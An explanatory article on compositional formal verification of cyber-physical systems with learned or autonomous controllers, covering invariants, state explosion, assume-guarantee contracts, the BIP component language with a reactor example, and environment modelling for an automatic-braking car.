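# Compositional formal verification of cyber-physical systems with autonomous controllers

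## Systems of components, their controllers and what it means to verify them

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software and a physical process continually act on each other, such as a warehouse robot, an infusion pump or a modern car. Verifying such a system means determining whether it meets a set of requirements. The verification is *formal* when the requirements are mathematical statements and the evidence is a proof or an exhaustive search by computer. In *compositional* verification, engineers establish properties of each component separately, then use them to derive the property they want for the whole machine. This approach matured on digital circuits and embedded software. Its use on machines whose controllers are produced by training, or choose their own course of action, is newer and much less settled.

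### One turn of the loop

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses the running example of a car that must brake automatically before it gets too close to the car in front. Its radar, laser and camera each provide a distance reading. The camera's reading comes from a neural network, a function whose many numerical parameters are set by training on examples. A few lines of code take the median of the three readings. A control system (along with a planner for route and speed in a more complete car) turns that median into a throttle or brake command, which an actuator carries out.

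In an illustrative case, the car is moving at 20 m/s towards a stationary car 40 m ahead while it is snowing. The radar reads 40.3 m, the laser reads 15 m because snowflakes block its beam, and the network estimates 39.8 m. The median is 39.8 m, which is below the control system's danger threshold of 40 m for this speed, so the system commands full braking. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², a tenth of a second later the car is moving at 19.4 m/s and the gap is 38.0 m. The sensors then measure the new gap, which depends partly on the last command, and the cycle repeats.

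The controller, physical process and sensors form a *closed loop*, in which each affects the next, so a good score for one part is weak evidence that the whole system works. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that strong benchmark results for the large models now entering vehicles and drones do not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly. For example, a camera network that misjudges one image in a hundred may be harmless if its errors are scattered, because the median discards them, but the same error rate could be fatal if the errors all fall on consecutive images of one white lorry, in snow, when the laser is out of action.

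### States, properties and simpler models

The *state* of a system is all the information needed at an instant to determine what can happen next. In this example, it consists of the gap, the speed and the last command. A *transition* is a step from one state to another, such as the tenth-of-a-second step above. A state is *reachable* if some sequence of transitions leads to it from a starting state. The definition of a state allows a gap of 1 m at a speed of 20 m/s, and the engineer needs to know whether the car can ever reach such a state.

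A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, for instance that the gap never falls below 2 m. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as the car reaching its destination. A finite recording can refute a safety property but never a liveness property, since the car might still arrive after the recording ends. A requirement with a deadline is a safety property, even when it sounds like a liveness property. *Asynchronous Composition of LTL Properties over Infinite and Finite Traces* (Bombardelli and Tonetta, 2023) quotes a requirement from the car industry that a brake signal must reach the actuator within two steps once the emergency-braking module becomes active. A log in which the signal misses this deadline refutes the requirement.

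To prove a safety property, one looks for an *invariant* (a statement true in every reachable state) that rules out the bad states. The standard way to prove that a statement is an invariant is to check that it holds at the start and that every transition preserves it. In *Compositional Verification for Component-based Systems and Application*, Bensalem, Bozga and colleagues (2010) call a statement that passes this check an inductive invariant. They also count any statement that an inductive invariant implies as an invariant.

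The distinction bites at once. "The gap is at least 2 m" fails the check even for a safe car, because a state with a gap of 3 m and a speed of 20 m/s satisfies it and the next transition breaks it. The car never reaches that state, but the bare statement leaves that fact out. The repair is to prove something stronger, namely that the gap exceeds the stopping distance by at least 2 m:

$$d - \frac{v^2}{2b} \ge 2,$$

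where $d$ is the gap, $v$ the speed and $b$ the deceleration. Full braking leaves the left-hand side unchanged, so braking cannot break the statement, and what remains to show is that the control system starts braking before the margin is gone. As Bensalem and colleagues stress, the theorem that a suitable stronger statement always exists gives no clue about how to find it.

Real systems are often too complicated to verify directly, so engineers verify a model instead, as *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes. An *abstraction* is a simpler model that stands in for a component. The useful kind is an *over-approximation*, which includes every behaviour the real component has and possibly some it cannot have. A proof about an over-approximation is sound, meaning that it carries over to the real component, because if nothing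 in the larger set of behaviours is bad, nothing in the smaller set inside it is bad either.

A collision in the model does not imply that the real car can collide. Suppose the model keeps the gap but drops the speed, so that the car may have any speed up to 20 m/s at any moment. The model then contains a run in which the car creeps to within 3 m of the obstacle, jumps to 20 m/s and hits it. A verification tool will output this run as a *counterexample*, but it is a false alarm because a real car cannot change speed instantly. The engineer can put speed back into the model and rerun the tool, but this adds states. Adding enough detail can be infeasible for the world outside the car. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) expect over-approximate models of city traffic to yield so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

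A model that omits a real behaviour, such as a patch of ice that halves the deceleration, is more dangerous than one that produces false alarms, because the proof can succeed and still be wrong about the car, whereas false alarms are at least noticeable. The statement to prove therefore always includes the environment. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes this as $E, M \models P$, meaning that the model $M$ satisfies the property $P$ in environment $E$. A proof of that statement does not cover any environment outside $E$.

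### State explosion

Searching every state of a system becomes impractical as the number of components grows. Suppose a system has 20 components with 10 states each. The components have 200 states in total when considered separately, but a state of the whole system is one choice of state for every component, which makes $10^{20}$ combinations. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years, and adding another 10-state component would multiply that time by ten.

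This growth is called *state explosion*. McMillan, in *Symbolic Model Checking*, describes it as exponential in the number of components, and Clarke, Klieber and colleagues (2012) describe it as exponential in the number of state variables. The figure of $10^{20}$ is an upper bound, since many combinations are usually unreachable. Symbolic methods can represent huge sets of states as formulas instead of listing each state, which makes it possible to check much larger systems, though their size is still limited. Cyber-physical systems also require some abstraction, because gap and speed are real numbers and so the car alone has infinitely many states.

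### Contracts and the compositional rule

Checking the 200 separate states is not equivalent to checking the $10^{20}$ combined ones, because each component's behaviour depends on the inputs it receives from the others. A useful statement about a component therefore has to include the conditions under which it holds. A *contract* is a pair $(A, G)$, where $A$ is an assumption about the component's surroundings and $G$ is the guarantee the component gives when the assumption holds. The component satisfies the contract when $A \Rightarrow G$ ("A implies G") is true of all its behaviour. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) expresses the same idea by defining an implementation of the contract as a component that delivers $G$ in combination with every environment that satisfies $A$.

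In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), a component satisfies a contract if, in every situation, either the assumption fails or the guarantee holds. Any component therefore satisfies a contract whose assumption is impossible. Verifying a component against its contract shows only that the guarantee holds when the assumption does, so someone must still show that the assumption holds.

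Vin and colleagues write contracts of this kind for the braking car. The radar's distance is accurate to within a known error if the car in front has at least a certain width. The laser's is accurate if there is no rain or snow in the air. The control system outputs full braking whenever the estimated distance is below the danger threshold, and the actuator then slows the car by a stated amount. The formulas in these contracts may refer to the true positions of objects as well as to signals inside the car. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) uses a narrower format, with assumptions on a component's inputs and guarantees on its outputs. Perception is hard to express in that format because accuracy is a relation between an output and the world, and the true distance is not a signal in the system.

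Bensalem and colleagues give the general shape of a compositional rule:

$$\frac{B_1\langle\Phi_1\rangle \qquad B_2\langle\Phi_2\rangle \qquad C(\Phi_1,\Phi_2,\Phi)}{B_1\parallel B_2\,\langle\Phi\rangle}$$

The combined system has the global property $\Phi$ if component $B_1$ has the local property $\Phi_1$, component $B_2$ has the local property $\Phi_2$, and a condition $C$ connects $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ to $\Phi$, given how the components run together. The rule extends to any number of components.

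The difficult part is $C$, which for the braking car reduces to arithmetic. Suppose perception guarantees an error of at most 0.5 m, the control system guarantees full braking at any estimate of 40 m or less, and the actuator guarantees 6 m/s². In the worst case, the estimate is just above 40 m when the true gap is 39.5 m. The car covers another 2 m before the next reading and then needs 33.3 m to stop, so it comes to rest 4.2 m from the obstacle, which is more than the required 2 m. A full proof has to repeat this calculation for every speed. If perception instead guarantees an error of at most 5 m, all the components can still satisfy their contracts, but the same calculation gives −0.3 m, which is a collision.

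When all components step at the same moment, their local properties can be combined by joining them with "and". Bombardelli and Tonetta address the case where components step at different times. A component's next step may then come many system steps later, and its inputs may have changed in the meantime. A component may also stop running permanently, which is a natural way to represent a crash. In their automotive example, a watchdog runs periodically beside the brake actuator, and the analysis can determine whether the braking requirement still holds if the actuator fails.

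A well-known practical weakness of contracts is that somebody has to find the right assumptions. Bensalem and colleagues list this and finding a good way to divide the system as the main difficulties of assume-guarantee methods. Their method, for models in the component language BIP (Behavior, Interaction, Priority), needs only guarantees from the components and computes the rest from how they synchronise.

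### Three ways to divide the problem

Verification can be divided *by component*. The sensors, control system and actuator each get a property, and the remaining step is to show that each component's guarantees imply its neighbour's assumptions. Other divisions need not follow the machine's parts.

Division *by phase* splits the task into consecutive stages. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022) considers robots with long missions, specified in a logic that describes the order of events, and a set of neural network controllers, each trained for a simpler sub-task. The problem is to find a sequence of these controllers that completes the mission from every starting state in a given set, or to determine that none exists. Verification depends mainly on the hand-over between controllers, because the next controller must work from every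 state in which the previous one might finish.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem *by situation*. It splits a task such as car navigation into scenarios, one for each environment condition, and gives each scenario its own compact statistical model of how well the neural perception performs there. The scenarios must cover the conditions the vehicle will meet. Because those conditions can change mid-journey, the paper also gives a proof rule that bounds the probability of error however they vary.

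Engineers can combine these ways of dividing the problem. Vin and colleagues divide their car by component and then divide the perception contract by situation, separating the drives in which both radar and laser meet their manufacturers' conditions from the rest. A proof is possible for the first group, despite the neural network, because the median of three readings is accurate whenever two of them are. Only the remaining drives need testing.

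### What a learned controller changes

A *learned controller* is a controller whose mapping from inputs to actions comes from training. The braking car's network supplies an estimate to a control system that people wrote, so strictly speaking the car does not have a learned controller. The obstacles to proof are much the same wherever the network is in the control loop.

The first of them directly affects the compositional rule, which needs a property for every component. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a module that tells humans apart from other objects, and it is hard to think of an answer. The 2019 paper presenting the testing toolkit *VERIFAI* describes specifying such perception components as extremely difficult, if not impossible. A programmer can read the braking rule in the control system's code and compare it with what the designers intended, but a neural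 network contains no written rule to compare.

Seshia and colleagues propose to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead, or at least of a sub-system that contains the network and has a precise requirement. For example, the requirement to keep a minimum distance from any object is easy to formalise without referring to learning. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, apply this approach to an earlier emergency-braking model that uses a deep network for perception. Their method combines an analysis of the network with a search for runs that violate the system's requirement, so a perception error counts when it leads the car to violate that requirement.

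A part-by-part proof, though, needs specifications below the level of the whole car, and the sub-system option provides them. One can formalise, test and, with the help of a radar and a laser, sometimes prove that a distance estimate is within 0.5 m of the true distance, whereas nobody can formally define what a picture of a car is.

Size is another difficulty. In 2017, when Seshia and colleagues revised their paper, a network with thousands of parameters was already hard to model, and current networks are far larger. The number of possible inputs is an even greater problem. A grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about $10^{24{,}000}$ possible values, compared with $10^{20}$ in the earlier example.

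A proof about a network covers only one setting of its parameters, so engineers need a new proof each time they retrain it on new data. Vin and colleagues note that even small changes of this kind can invalidate all the analysis done so far if engineers have treated the system as a single block. This is probably the best practical argument for verifying components separately. If the retrained network keeps the same place in the system and the same contract, engineers have to prove again that it meets the contract, but they can keep the results for the brakes.

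None of this applies to a controller merely because it is autonomous. Leahy and colleagues describe an autonomous system as one that is given a goal and decides for itself how to achieve it, in an environment too varied to program a response for each case. They would call a robot that works alone on an assembly line, under strictly controlled conditions, automated. Training is not part of either definition. An autonomous controller can be an ordinary program with explicit goals and rules for choosing among plans, while a network that only estimates distances is learned but not autonomous. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop of verification and robotics researchers, describes a programmed example, a robot assistant in a house at the University of Hertfordshire. High-level rules govern the robot's movement, speech and lights, and researchers checked its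 decision-making by exhaustively searching a model. According to the workshop's participants, programmed decision-making is often more transparent and easier to verify, but learning typically scales better. The braking car combines the two approaches, using a network to process the camera images and a few readable lines of code to decide whether to brake.

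## How BIP describes components and their interactions

BIP is a language for modelling a system as a set of components with explicitly defined interactions. Researchers at Verimag, a computer science laboratory in Grenoble, developed it for embedded software. The name stands for the three layers of a model: behaviour (what each component can do), interaction (which steps of different components happen as a single step) and priority (which interaction goes ahead when several are possible).

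### A single component

Bensalem and colleagues define an *atomic component*, the smallest unit of a model, as

$$B = (L, P, T, X, \{g_\tau\}_{\tau\in T}, \{f_\tau\}_{\tau\in T}).$$

$L$ is a finite set of *locations*, which are modes such as "heating" and "cooling". $P$ is a set of ports, the named actions through which the component takes part in interactions. $X$ is a set of variables, such as a temperature. $T$ is a set of transitions, each leading from one location to another (or back to the same one) and labeled with one port. Each transition $\tau$ has a *guard* $g_\tau$, a condition on the variables that must hold before the transition can happen. It also has an *update* $f_\tau$, which relates the variables' values before the transition to their values after it.

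A component's state is its location and the values of its variables, so a component with two locations and one integer variable can have infinitely many states. Because updates are relations, the same old value can have several possible new values. In practice, modellers mostly write updates as C++ assignments and functions, which give one result each time.

### Interactions

An interaction is a set of ports with at most one port from each component. The modeller chooses a set $\gamma$ of allowed interactions. An interaction is *enabled* when every component that has a port in it can take a transition with that port from its current state. All those transitions then happen as a single step, while the other components stay as they are. Bliudze (2024), in *Contributions to the Rigorous Design of Concurrent Component-Based Software and Systems*, writes this as a rule:

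$$\frac{a\in\gamma \qquad q_i \xrightarrow{\,a\cap P_i\,} q_i' \ \text{ for } i\in I \qquad q_i' = q_i \ \text{ for } i\notin I}{(q_1,\dots,q_n) \xrightarrow{\;a\;} (q_1',\dots,q_n')}$$

Here $q_i$ is the state of component $i$, and $I$ is the set of components with a port in $a$. If everything above the line is true, the composed system has the transition below it, and it has no other transitions. The composed system is also a component, with the interactions as its ports, so modellers can build larger systems from composed ones. Each of its guards joins the guards of the participating transitions with "and".

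In the full language, an interaction can also have its own guard and copy data between components, as Bliudze, Cimatti and colleagues explain in *Formal verification of infinite-state BIP models*. BIP components share no variables, so in a BIP model of the braking car, the radar could pass its reading to the code that takes the median only through an interaction. The interaction first copies the data, and then each participating component runs its own update on the values it has received.

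Listing every interaction quickly becomes impractical. One sender with ten receivers, each of which may or may not be listening, gives 1,024 possible interactions. Modellers therefore use *connectors*, in which each port is either a *trigger* or a *synchron*. If all the ports are synchrons, the connector stands for a single interaction of all of them (a rendezvous). If at least one port is a trigger, it stands for every subset that includes a trigger (a broadcast). A trigger $p$ with synchrons $q$ and $r$ gives $\{p\}$, $\{p,q\}$, $\{p,r\}$ and $\{p,q,r\}$. Connectors can also contain other connectors. Nesting a broadcast from $q$ to $r$ inside a broadcast from $p$ gives a chain in which $r$ can take part only if $q$ does.

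### Priorities

A priority model is a strict partial order on the allowed interactions. The relation $a \prec b$ means that $a$ cannot happen in any state where $b$ is enabled. Priorities can therefore only remove interactions from the enabled set.

In a small example from Bliudze, one component moves from location 1 to location 2 by port $p$ and then to location 3 by port $q$. Another moves from location 1 to location 2 by port $r$. The allowed interactions are $\{p\}$, $\{q\}$, $\{r\}$ and $\{q,r\}$. When the first component is in location 2 and the second is in location 1, the system can do $q$ alone, $r$ alone or both together. With the priorities $\{q\}\prec\{q,r\}$ and $\{r\}\prec\{q,r\}$, only the joint step remains. If the second component has already moved, the joint step is not enabled, so $q$ can happen alone. The priorities cut the composed system from eight transitions to six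 and, if both components start in location 1, prevent the first from reaching location 3 while the second is still in location 1.

This preference for larger interactions over the smaller ones they contain is called maximal progress, and it is the default in Verimag's tools. Without it, a sender could broadcast with no receiver taking part, even when every receiver was ready.

Priorities cannot cause a *deadlock*, a state in which no interaction is possible, as long as the priority order has no cycles. If any interactions are enabled, at least one of them has no enabled interaction above it, and the filter lets that one through. The BIP compiler checks for cycles, according to Verimag's release notes. Since priorities only remove transitions, any safety property that holds without them also holds with them. Bensalem and colleagues leave priorities out of their proof method, so its proofs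 remain valid when priorities are added, but it can produce false alarms about states the priorities rule out.

### Why the separation helps

A BIP component contains no reference to its partners, and the connectors have no state of their own. In ordinary concurrent programs, the locks and messages that coordinate components are scattered through their code, so it is hard to analyse one thread without the others.

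If interactions carry no data, an invariant proved for a component alone remains true whatever the component is connected to. Such interactions only restrict when the component's transitions can happen, so inside a larger system it reaches a subset of the states it could reach by itself. Engineers can therefore rearrange the connectors without redoing the proof. This guarantee no longer holds once interactions copy data, because an interaction can write a value that the component would never have computed. Bensalem and colleagues exclude data transfer to make decomposition easier, and they call the exclusion a severe limitation in practice.

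The separation also lets a verification tool use a different technique for each layer. Bliudze and colleagues built a search that uses formulas for the variables inside components and enumerates the interactions one by one. Two interactions that share no component generally lead to the same state in either order, so the search can often explore one order and skip the other. The tool can identify such interactions directly from the model. In their experiments, skipping redundant orders saved time on almost all the benchmarks, although the bookkeeping occasionally took more time than it saved.

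### A reactor with two cooling rods

Bensalem and colleagues use a reactor tank as their running example. The coolant must stay between 100 and 1000 degrees, and it heats up by 1 degree per second. When it reaches 1000 degrees, one of two independent control rods must move in, after which the coolant cools by 2 degrees per second. After moving, a rod must rest for 3600 seconds before it can move again. If cooling is needed and no rod is available, the reactor must shut down completely.

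The BIP model has three atomic components: Controller, Rod1 and Rod2. The Controller has a variable $\theta$ for the temperature, and Rod1 and Rod2 have timers $t_1$ and $t_2$. The rods differ only in name, so the table below gives one set of transitions for Rod$i$, where $i$ is 1 or 2. A dash means no condition, or no change that matters.

| Component | From | Port | Guard | Update | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
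| Controller | heating | tick | $\theta < 1000$ | $\theta := \theta + 1$ | heating |
| Controller | heating | cool | $\theta = 1000$ | – | cooling |
| Controller | cooling | tick | $\theta > 100$ | $\theta := \theta - 2$ | cooling |
| Controller | cooling | heat | $\theta = 100$ | – | heating |
| Rod$i$ | out | tick$i$ | – | $t_i := t_i + 1$ | out |
| Rod$i$ | out | cool$i$ | $t_i \ge 3600$ | – | in |
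| Rod$i$ | in | tick$i$ | – | – | in |
| Rod$i$ | in | rest$i$ | – | $t_i := 0$ | out |

Five interactions connect the components:

$$\{tick, tick1, tick2\},\quad \{cool, cool1\},\quad \{cool, cool2\},\quad \{heat, rest1\},\quad \{heat, rest2\}.$$

The system starts with the Controller heating at $\theta = 100$, both rods out, and both timers at 3600, so either rod is ready for use.

The tick interaction represents the passing of one second and involves all three components because time passes for all of them. After 900 ticks the temperature is 1000 degrees and the guard on the Controller's tick is false, so no more time can pass until a rod moves in. Because both rods are ready, $\{cool, cool1\}$ and $\{cool, cool2\}$ are both enabled. The model doesn't specify which one occurs, so verification has to cover both. A designer who wanted to use Rod1 first could add the priority $\{cool, cool2\}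 \prec \{cool, cool1\}$.

Suppose Rod1 moves in. After another 450 ticks, the temperature returns to 100 degrees. The only enabled interaction is now $\{heat, rest1\}$, since Rod2 is out and cannot take part in rest2. Rod1 moves out, its timer restarts from zero, and heating resumes.

If the temperature reaches 1000 degrees when both rods are out and neither timer has reached 3600, no interaction is enabled. This deadlock represents the complete shutdown. The goal of verification is to determine whether the system can reach the deadlock from its starting state.

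### From model to running program

*Rigorous Component-Based System Design Using the BIP Framework* (Basu, Bensalem and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool chain that turns such models into programs. Translators convert several other languages into BIP, including C, Simulink and Lustre (a language for real-time control software). Engineers then add a model of the hardware, and the compiler generates C++ code. Each transformation is meant to preserve the model's observable behaviour, and therefore the safety properties that engineers have already proved.

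That preservation depends on the tools being correct. Bliudze compares them with gcc, a compiler that programmers trust mainly because many people have used it for a long time. BIP's tools have no such history, so he would prefer formally verified transformations.

A general-purpose program called the *engine* runs the generated code. It finds the enabled interactions, applies the priorities, chooses an interaction, copies any data and triggers the participating components' transitions. In the multithreaded version, each component has its own thread and communicates only with the engine. *Engine-Based Compilation*, a description of the tools, says an engine can be used to run the system, debug it, simulate a single run or explore every run the model allows.

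A system spread over several computers has no central engine that tracks every component, so the tools replace interactions with protocols that send and receive messages. In the reactor, both cool interactions need the Controller, and if two computers each started one of them, both rods would move in at the same time. The generated code therefore includes a layer that resolves such conflicts, for instance by passing a token around a ring.

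In the reactor model, time is another interaction. Verimag's *Code Generation Runtimes* describes a separate real-time engine with clocks, time constraints and urgency types, which determine how long an enabled transition may wait. In simulation mode, this engine assumes that code executes instantaneously, while in real-time mode it follows the computer's clock. A car that brakes in time in simulation may therefore brake too late in real-time mode. *Rigorous implementation of real-time systems* (Abdellatif, Combaz and Sifakis, 2013) describes correct and efficient real-time implementation as a generally open problem. A key issue is that whether a program meets its deadlines depends on the speed of the platform.

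For proofs, Verimag's own tool is D-Finder, which looks for deadlocks by computing invariants. Another route is to translate the model for nuXmv, a general model checker for systems with finitely or infinitely many states. Bliudze and colleagues give each component a variable for its location and keep its existing variables. They add a true-or-false variable for each port, which records whether the port is available, and one variable that names the chosen interaction. A single formula then describes every possible step:

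$$Tr = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n}\left(Tr_{e_i} \wedge Tr_{p_i}\right) \wedge Tr_\Gamma \wedge Tr_\pi.$$

The four parts describe the components' transitions, the availability of ports, the conditions for each interaction and the priorities. The translation preserves the exact set of reachable states and also covers data transfer and priorities.

The experiments used 379 safe and unsafe models of various sizes, with a 15-minute limit for each. IC3, one of nuXmv's algorithms, solved the most overall and was better at proving safe models correct. The researchers' own search, with its optimisations switched on, was faster at finding counterexamples in unsafe models. The translation did not cover real-time BIP, but Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues later removed one obstacle to translating it by adding clocks to nuXmv in *Extending NUXMV with Timed Transition Systems and Timed Temporal Properties*. Mavridou,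 Laszka and colleagues (2019) use the same route outside cyber-physical systems in *VeriSolid*, which automatically generates BIP models of Ethereum blockchain programs and checks them with nuXmv.

### Putting a learned controller into the model

Suppose engineers replace the reactor's fixed rule with a neural network that reads the temperature every second and determines whether to start cooling. BIP can represent the network in three ways, and each has a different drawback.

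The most direct way to include the network is a function call. On each tick, the Controller's update calls the network as an external C++ function and stores the answer, and the guard on the cool transition tests that answer. The model therefore runs the same network that the engineers intend to install, including any mistakes in it. However, this method rules out proof for all but small networks, because a model checker needs a formula for every update, and the translation to nuXmv accepts only linear arithmetic, mainly on whole numbers. Exploring all runs with the engine also has limits. The engine tries every order of interactions, but it calls the network only on the inputs that the rest of the model supplies. If the external code keeps hidden state, the engine can miss behaviour even for those inputs.

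Engineers can instead leave the network out and use its contract. Suppose the contract guarantees that cooling starts between 900 and 1000 degrees. They then enable both tick and cool from 900 to 999 degrees, and only cool at 1000. This makes the Controller *nondeterministic*, meaning the model allows several next steps without specifying which one occurs. A proof about this model covers every network that satisfies the contract, including retrained ones.

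Using a contract leaves out everything else the engineers know about the network. The network might always wait until 990 degrees to start cooling, but the model also includes runs in which cooling always starts at 900 and the rods go in more often. A shutdown on one of those runs may be a false alarm. The model also doesn't represent how often errors occur, so it treats a network that makes a permitted error once a year the same as one that makes it every time.

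This replacement also exposes the original model's assumption that cooling reaches exactly 100 degrees. Cooling from 1000 degrees in steps of 2 does so, but cooling from 901 degrees would go from 101 to 99, which is below the limit. The Controller would then be stuck, because heat requires exactly 100 degrees and tick requires more than 100. The modeller would have to change both guards so that cooling stops at 101 degrees or below.

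Contracts for perception also need data transfer between components. To output any distance within 0.5 m of the true one, the stand-in component has to receive the true distance from a component that represents the world. Bensalem and colleagues suggest encoding data with finitely many values as one interaction per value, but distances of up to 100 m in steps of 1 cm would need about 10,000 interactions.

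The remaining option is a finite abstraction of the network. Bensalem and colleagues define such abstractions for ordinary components. They divide the states allowed by a known invariant into finitely many groups, and they keep a transition between two groups unless they can show that no real step corresponds to it. For the rods, one group contains every state in which the rod is out and its timer is at least 1. The cool transition is possible from the states in this group with a timer of 3600 or more, so the abstraction keeps it for the whole group. This is a sound over-approximation, but it lets the abstract rod move in after resting for one second instead of 3600.

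For a network that reads only the temperature, the abstraction can be exact, because a computer can run the network on all 901 whole-number temperatures from 100 to 1000. If the network also reads both timers, each with values from 0 to 3600, there are nearly 12 billion combinations. The engineers would probably group the values into ranges and prove which decisions are possible in each range, keeping both decisions wherever they cannot exclude one. They lose the differences within a range and have to redo the work after retraining. If they only sample a few inputs from each range, the result may omit real behaviour and is no longer an over-approximation. Neither exhaustive evaluation nor a simple grid of ranges is feasible for a camera image.

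### How FOCETA divided learning-enabled systems

The European Union's FOCETA project applied component modelling to a parking system, an infusion pump and other machines with learned components. The basic idea of FETLAS, a related research theme at Verimag, is to split the "autonomic function" into elementary functions so that designers can combine learned components with model-based ones.

*Continuous Engineering for Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Katsaros and colleagues, 2023) describes separate processes for designing learned components and for integrating them with conventional ones. It also distinguishes learned perception from learned control. Object detection has no natural formal specification, so the project relies on indirect evidence, such as tests of how small changes to an image affect the output. Control does have natural specifications, which engineers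 can use to guide training or to build a *shield*, a separate component that replaces a command when the estimated probability of violating a safety property is too high.

The design for automated parking shows how a requirement for the whole car becomes requirements for its components. The car must not cause a collision, and being hit while stationary does not count. The learned controller must therefore follow its path to within a maximum deviation. A rule-based emergency brake must stop the car whenever an obstacle is within a safety distance, which the engineers derive from that deviation and the maximum braking distance. The learned detector must recognise every obstacle within the safety distance. The requirements for the controller and the brake concern distances and commands, which are comparatively easy to formalise, so the hardest part of the safety argument now concerns the detector.

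The project extended BIP so that an atomic component can run a neural network, using what amounts to the function-call approach. *A Digital Twin prototype for traffic sign recognition* (AbdElSalam, Ali and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulated car that reads traffic signs and keeps to its lane. In the project's version of this system, BIP components recognise the speed signs and control the throttle and brakes, other simulators supply the surroundings and the car's motion, and separate robotics software steers. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official report, lists this mixture of model-based and data-driven components among the project's main achievements. The mixture precisely defines how the components coordinate but doesn't provide a formula for the network, so FOCETA checked system-level properties on simulated runs, using automatically generated monitors.

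### AADL, Ptolemy and hybrid automata

Frameworks related to BIP include AADL (Architecture Analysis and Design Language) and Ptolemy. AADL is an industrial standard for describing software together with the processors and buses it runs on. Ptolemy, from the University of California, Berkeley, lets designers combine different rules for time and communication, such as dataflow and discrete events, in one hierarchical model. Basu and colleagues, who developed BIP, argued in 2011 that AADL sacrifices rigour for generality and that Ptolemy is limited to specific models of computation. The criticism of Ptolemy seems harsh given how many such models it supports. BIP differs more clearly in using one set of rules for the whole system, which gives a verification tool a single definition to work with.

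A *hybrid automaton* also has locations and guarded transitions, but within each location its variables change continuously according to differential equations. Bensalem and colleagues converted the reactor model from a 1995 paper on such automata to one-second steps. The conversion misses no violation because the heating and cooling rates are constant and the temperature reaches its limits on whole seconds. One-second steps could miss a collision if the system were a fast-moving vehicle. Hybrid automata avoid that problem, but in general no algorithm can decide which of their states are reachable.

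Newer frameworks for learned systems define a component's interface differently. Vin and colleagues separate the signals a component exchanges with other components from its sensor readings and its actions on the world. BIP components interact only through ports, so a BIP model has to represent the world as another component.

### The state of the tools in 2026

The original BIP tools are no longer actively maintained. Verimag's latest listed release is from 30 April 2015, and the installation instructions specify Java 6 and give commands for a 2014 version of Ubuntu. As of 2026, Verimag keeps its BIP pages in an archive, with the download form under "Obsolete". The compiler's source code is in a public repository, but according to code.gouv.fr, a French government software catalogue, it has not been updated for about two years.

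Work on the language itself has continued. FOCETA's extension is from 2023, and in 2024 Bliudze described JavaBIP, which applies BIP's style of coordination to ordinary Java programs. *BehaVerify* (2026) compares its tool with BT2BIP, which uses BIP to verify behaviour trees, tree-shaped programs for choosing a robot's next action. BT2BIP timed out on temporal-logic requirements for the larger trees, while BehaVerify, which translates the trees for nuXmv, finished. A team starting now could still use BIP's definitions to structure a model and nuXmv to check it, but would probably have to revive or rewrite the code generator.

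## How the environment is modelled

A proof about a car covers the car in a described world, and engineers control the car far better than they control the world. An *environment model* is the formal statement of what that world may do, such as how hard other drivers brake or how far a gust can push a drone. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the link between a proof and reality as

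$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \;\wedge\; (w, e, m, x \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G).$$

Here $m$ is the model, $x$ is offline material such as training data, and $\hat{G}$ is the property engineers have proved about them. The real machine is $w$, the conditions it meets are $e$, and $G$ is the property people want the machine to have on the road. The assumption $A$ connects the model and offline material to the real machine and its conditions. If $A$ is false, the theorem still holds for the model but implies nothing about the machine.

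### One car following another

Two cars travel in the same lane at $v = 20$ m/s. The leader brakes as hard as it can, at $b_L$. The follower reacts after $t_r = 0.5$ s and then brakes at $b_F = 6$ m/s². If the leader brakes at least as hard as the follower, the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped, so the smallest starting gap that avoids a crash is

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b_F} - \frac{v^2}{2b_L}.$$

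If the leader can brake at 6 m/s² at most, both cars have a braking distance of 33.3 m. The follower also travels 10 m while reacting, so a 10 m gap is just enough to avoid a collision, with no space left between the cars when they stop. If the leader can brake at 9 m/s², it stops in 22.2 m. The follower still needs 43.3 m, so the gap has to be about 21 m.

The follower is the same car in both cases, and the required gap doubled because the assumed braking of the leading car changed. An engineer who assumes that the leader brakes at 6 m/s² can correctly prove that a 10 m gap is enough. If the leader instead brakes at 9 m/s², the verified car hits it about 1.9 s after the leader starts to brake, at a closing speed of about 8.6 m/s.

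### Anything within bounds

The simplest environment model is a nondeterministic component that may do anything within stated limits. In BIP, the leader could be an atomic component with a speed variable $v_L$ and a tick port. Its update on each tick of length $\Delta$ is the relation

$$\max(0,\; v_L - b_L\Delta) \;\le\; v_L' \;\le\; v_L + a_L\Delta,$$

where $a_L$ is the leader's greatest acceleration. A proof against this component covers every driver who stays within the limits, whether careful, drunk or automated. It needs no data on how often each kind of driver turns up. Aether, a method from DeVries (2021), has a similar structure: engineers write down what they know about the environment as a second system that interacts with the first, and check the design against it.

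Some researchers model the environment only as inputs to the controller. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) takes this approach to a rescue robot that lifts rubble off a trapped person. The researchers verified the robot's choices given its beliefs, and made no claim about what actually happens around it. They could not prove that the robot eventually believes the person to be free, because the model did not require its sensors ever to report that the area was clear. Liveness properties, which state that something eventually happens, usually need extra assumptions because an unconstrained environment may never produce the inputs they depend on.

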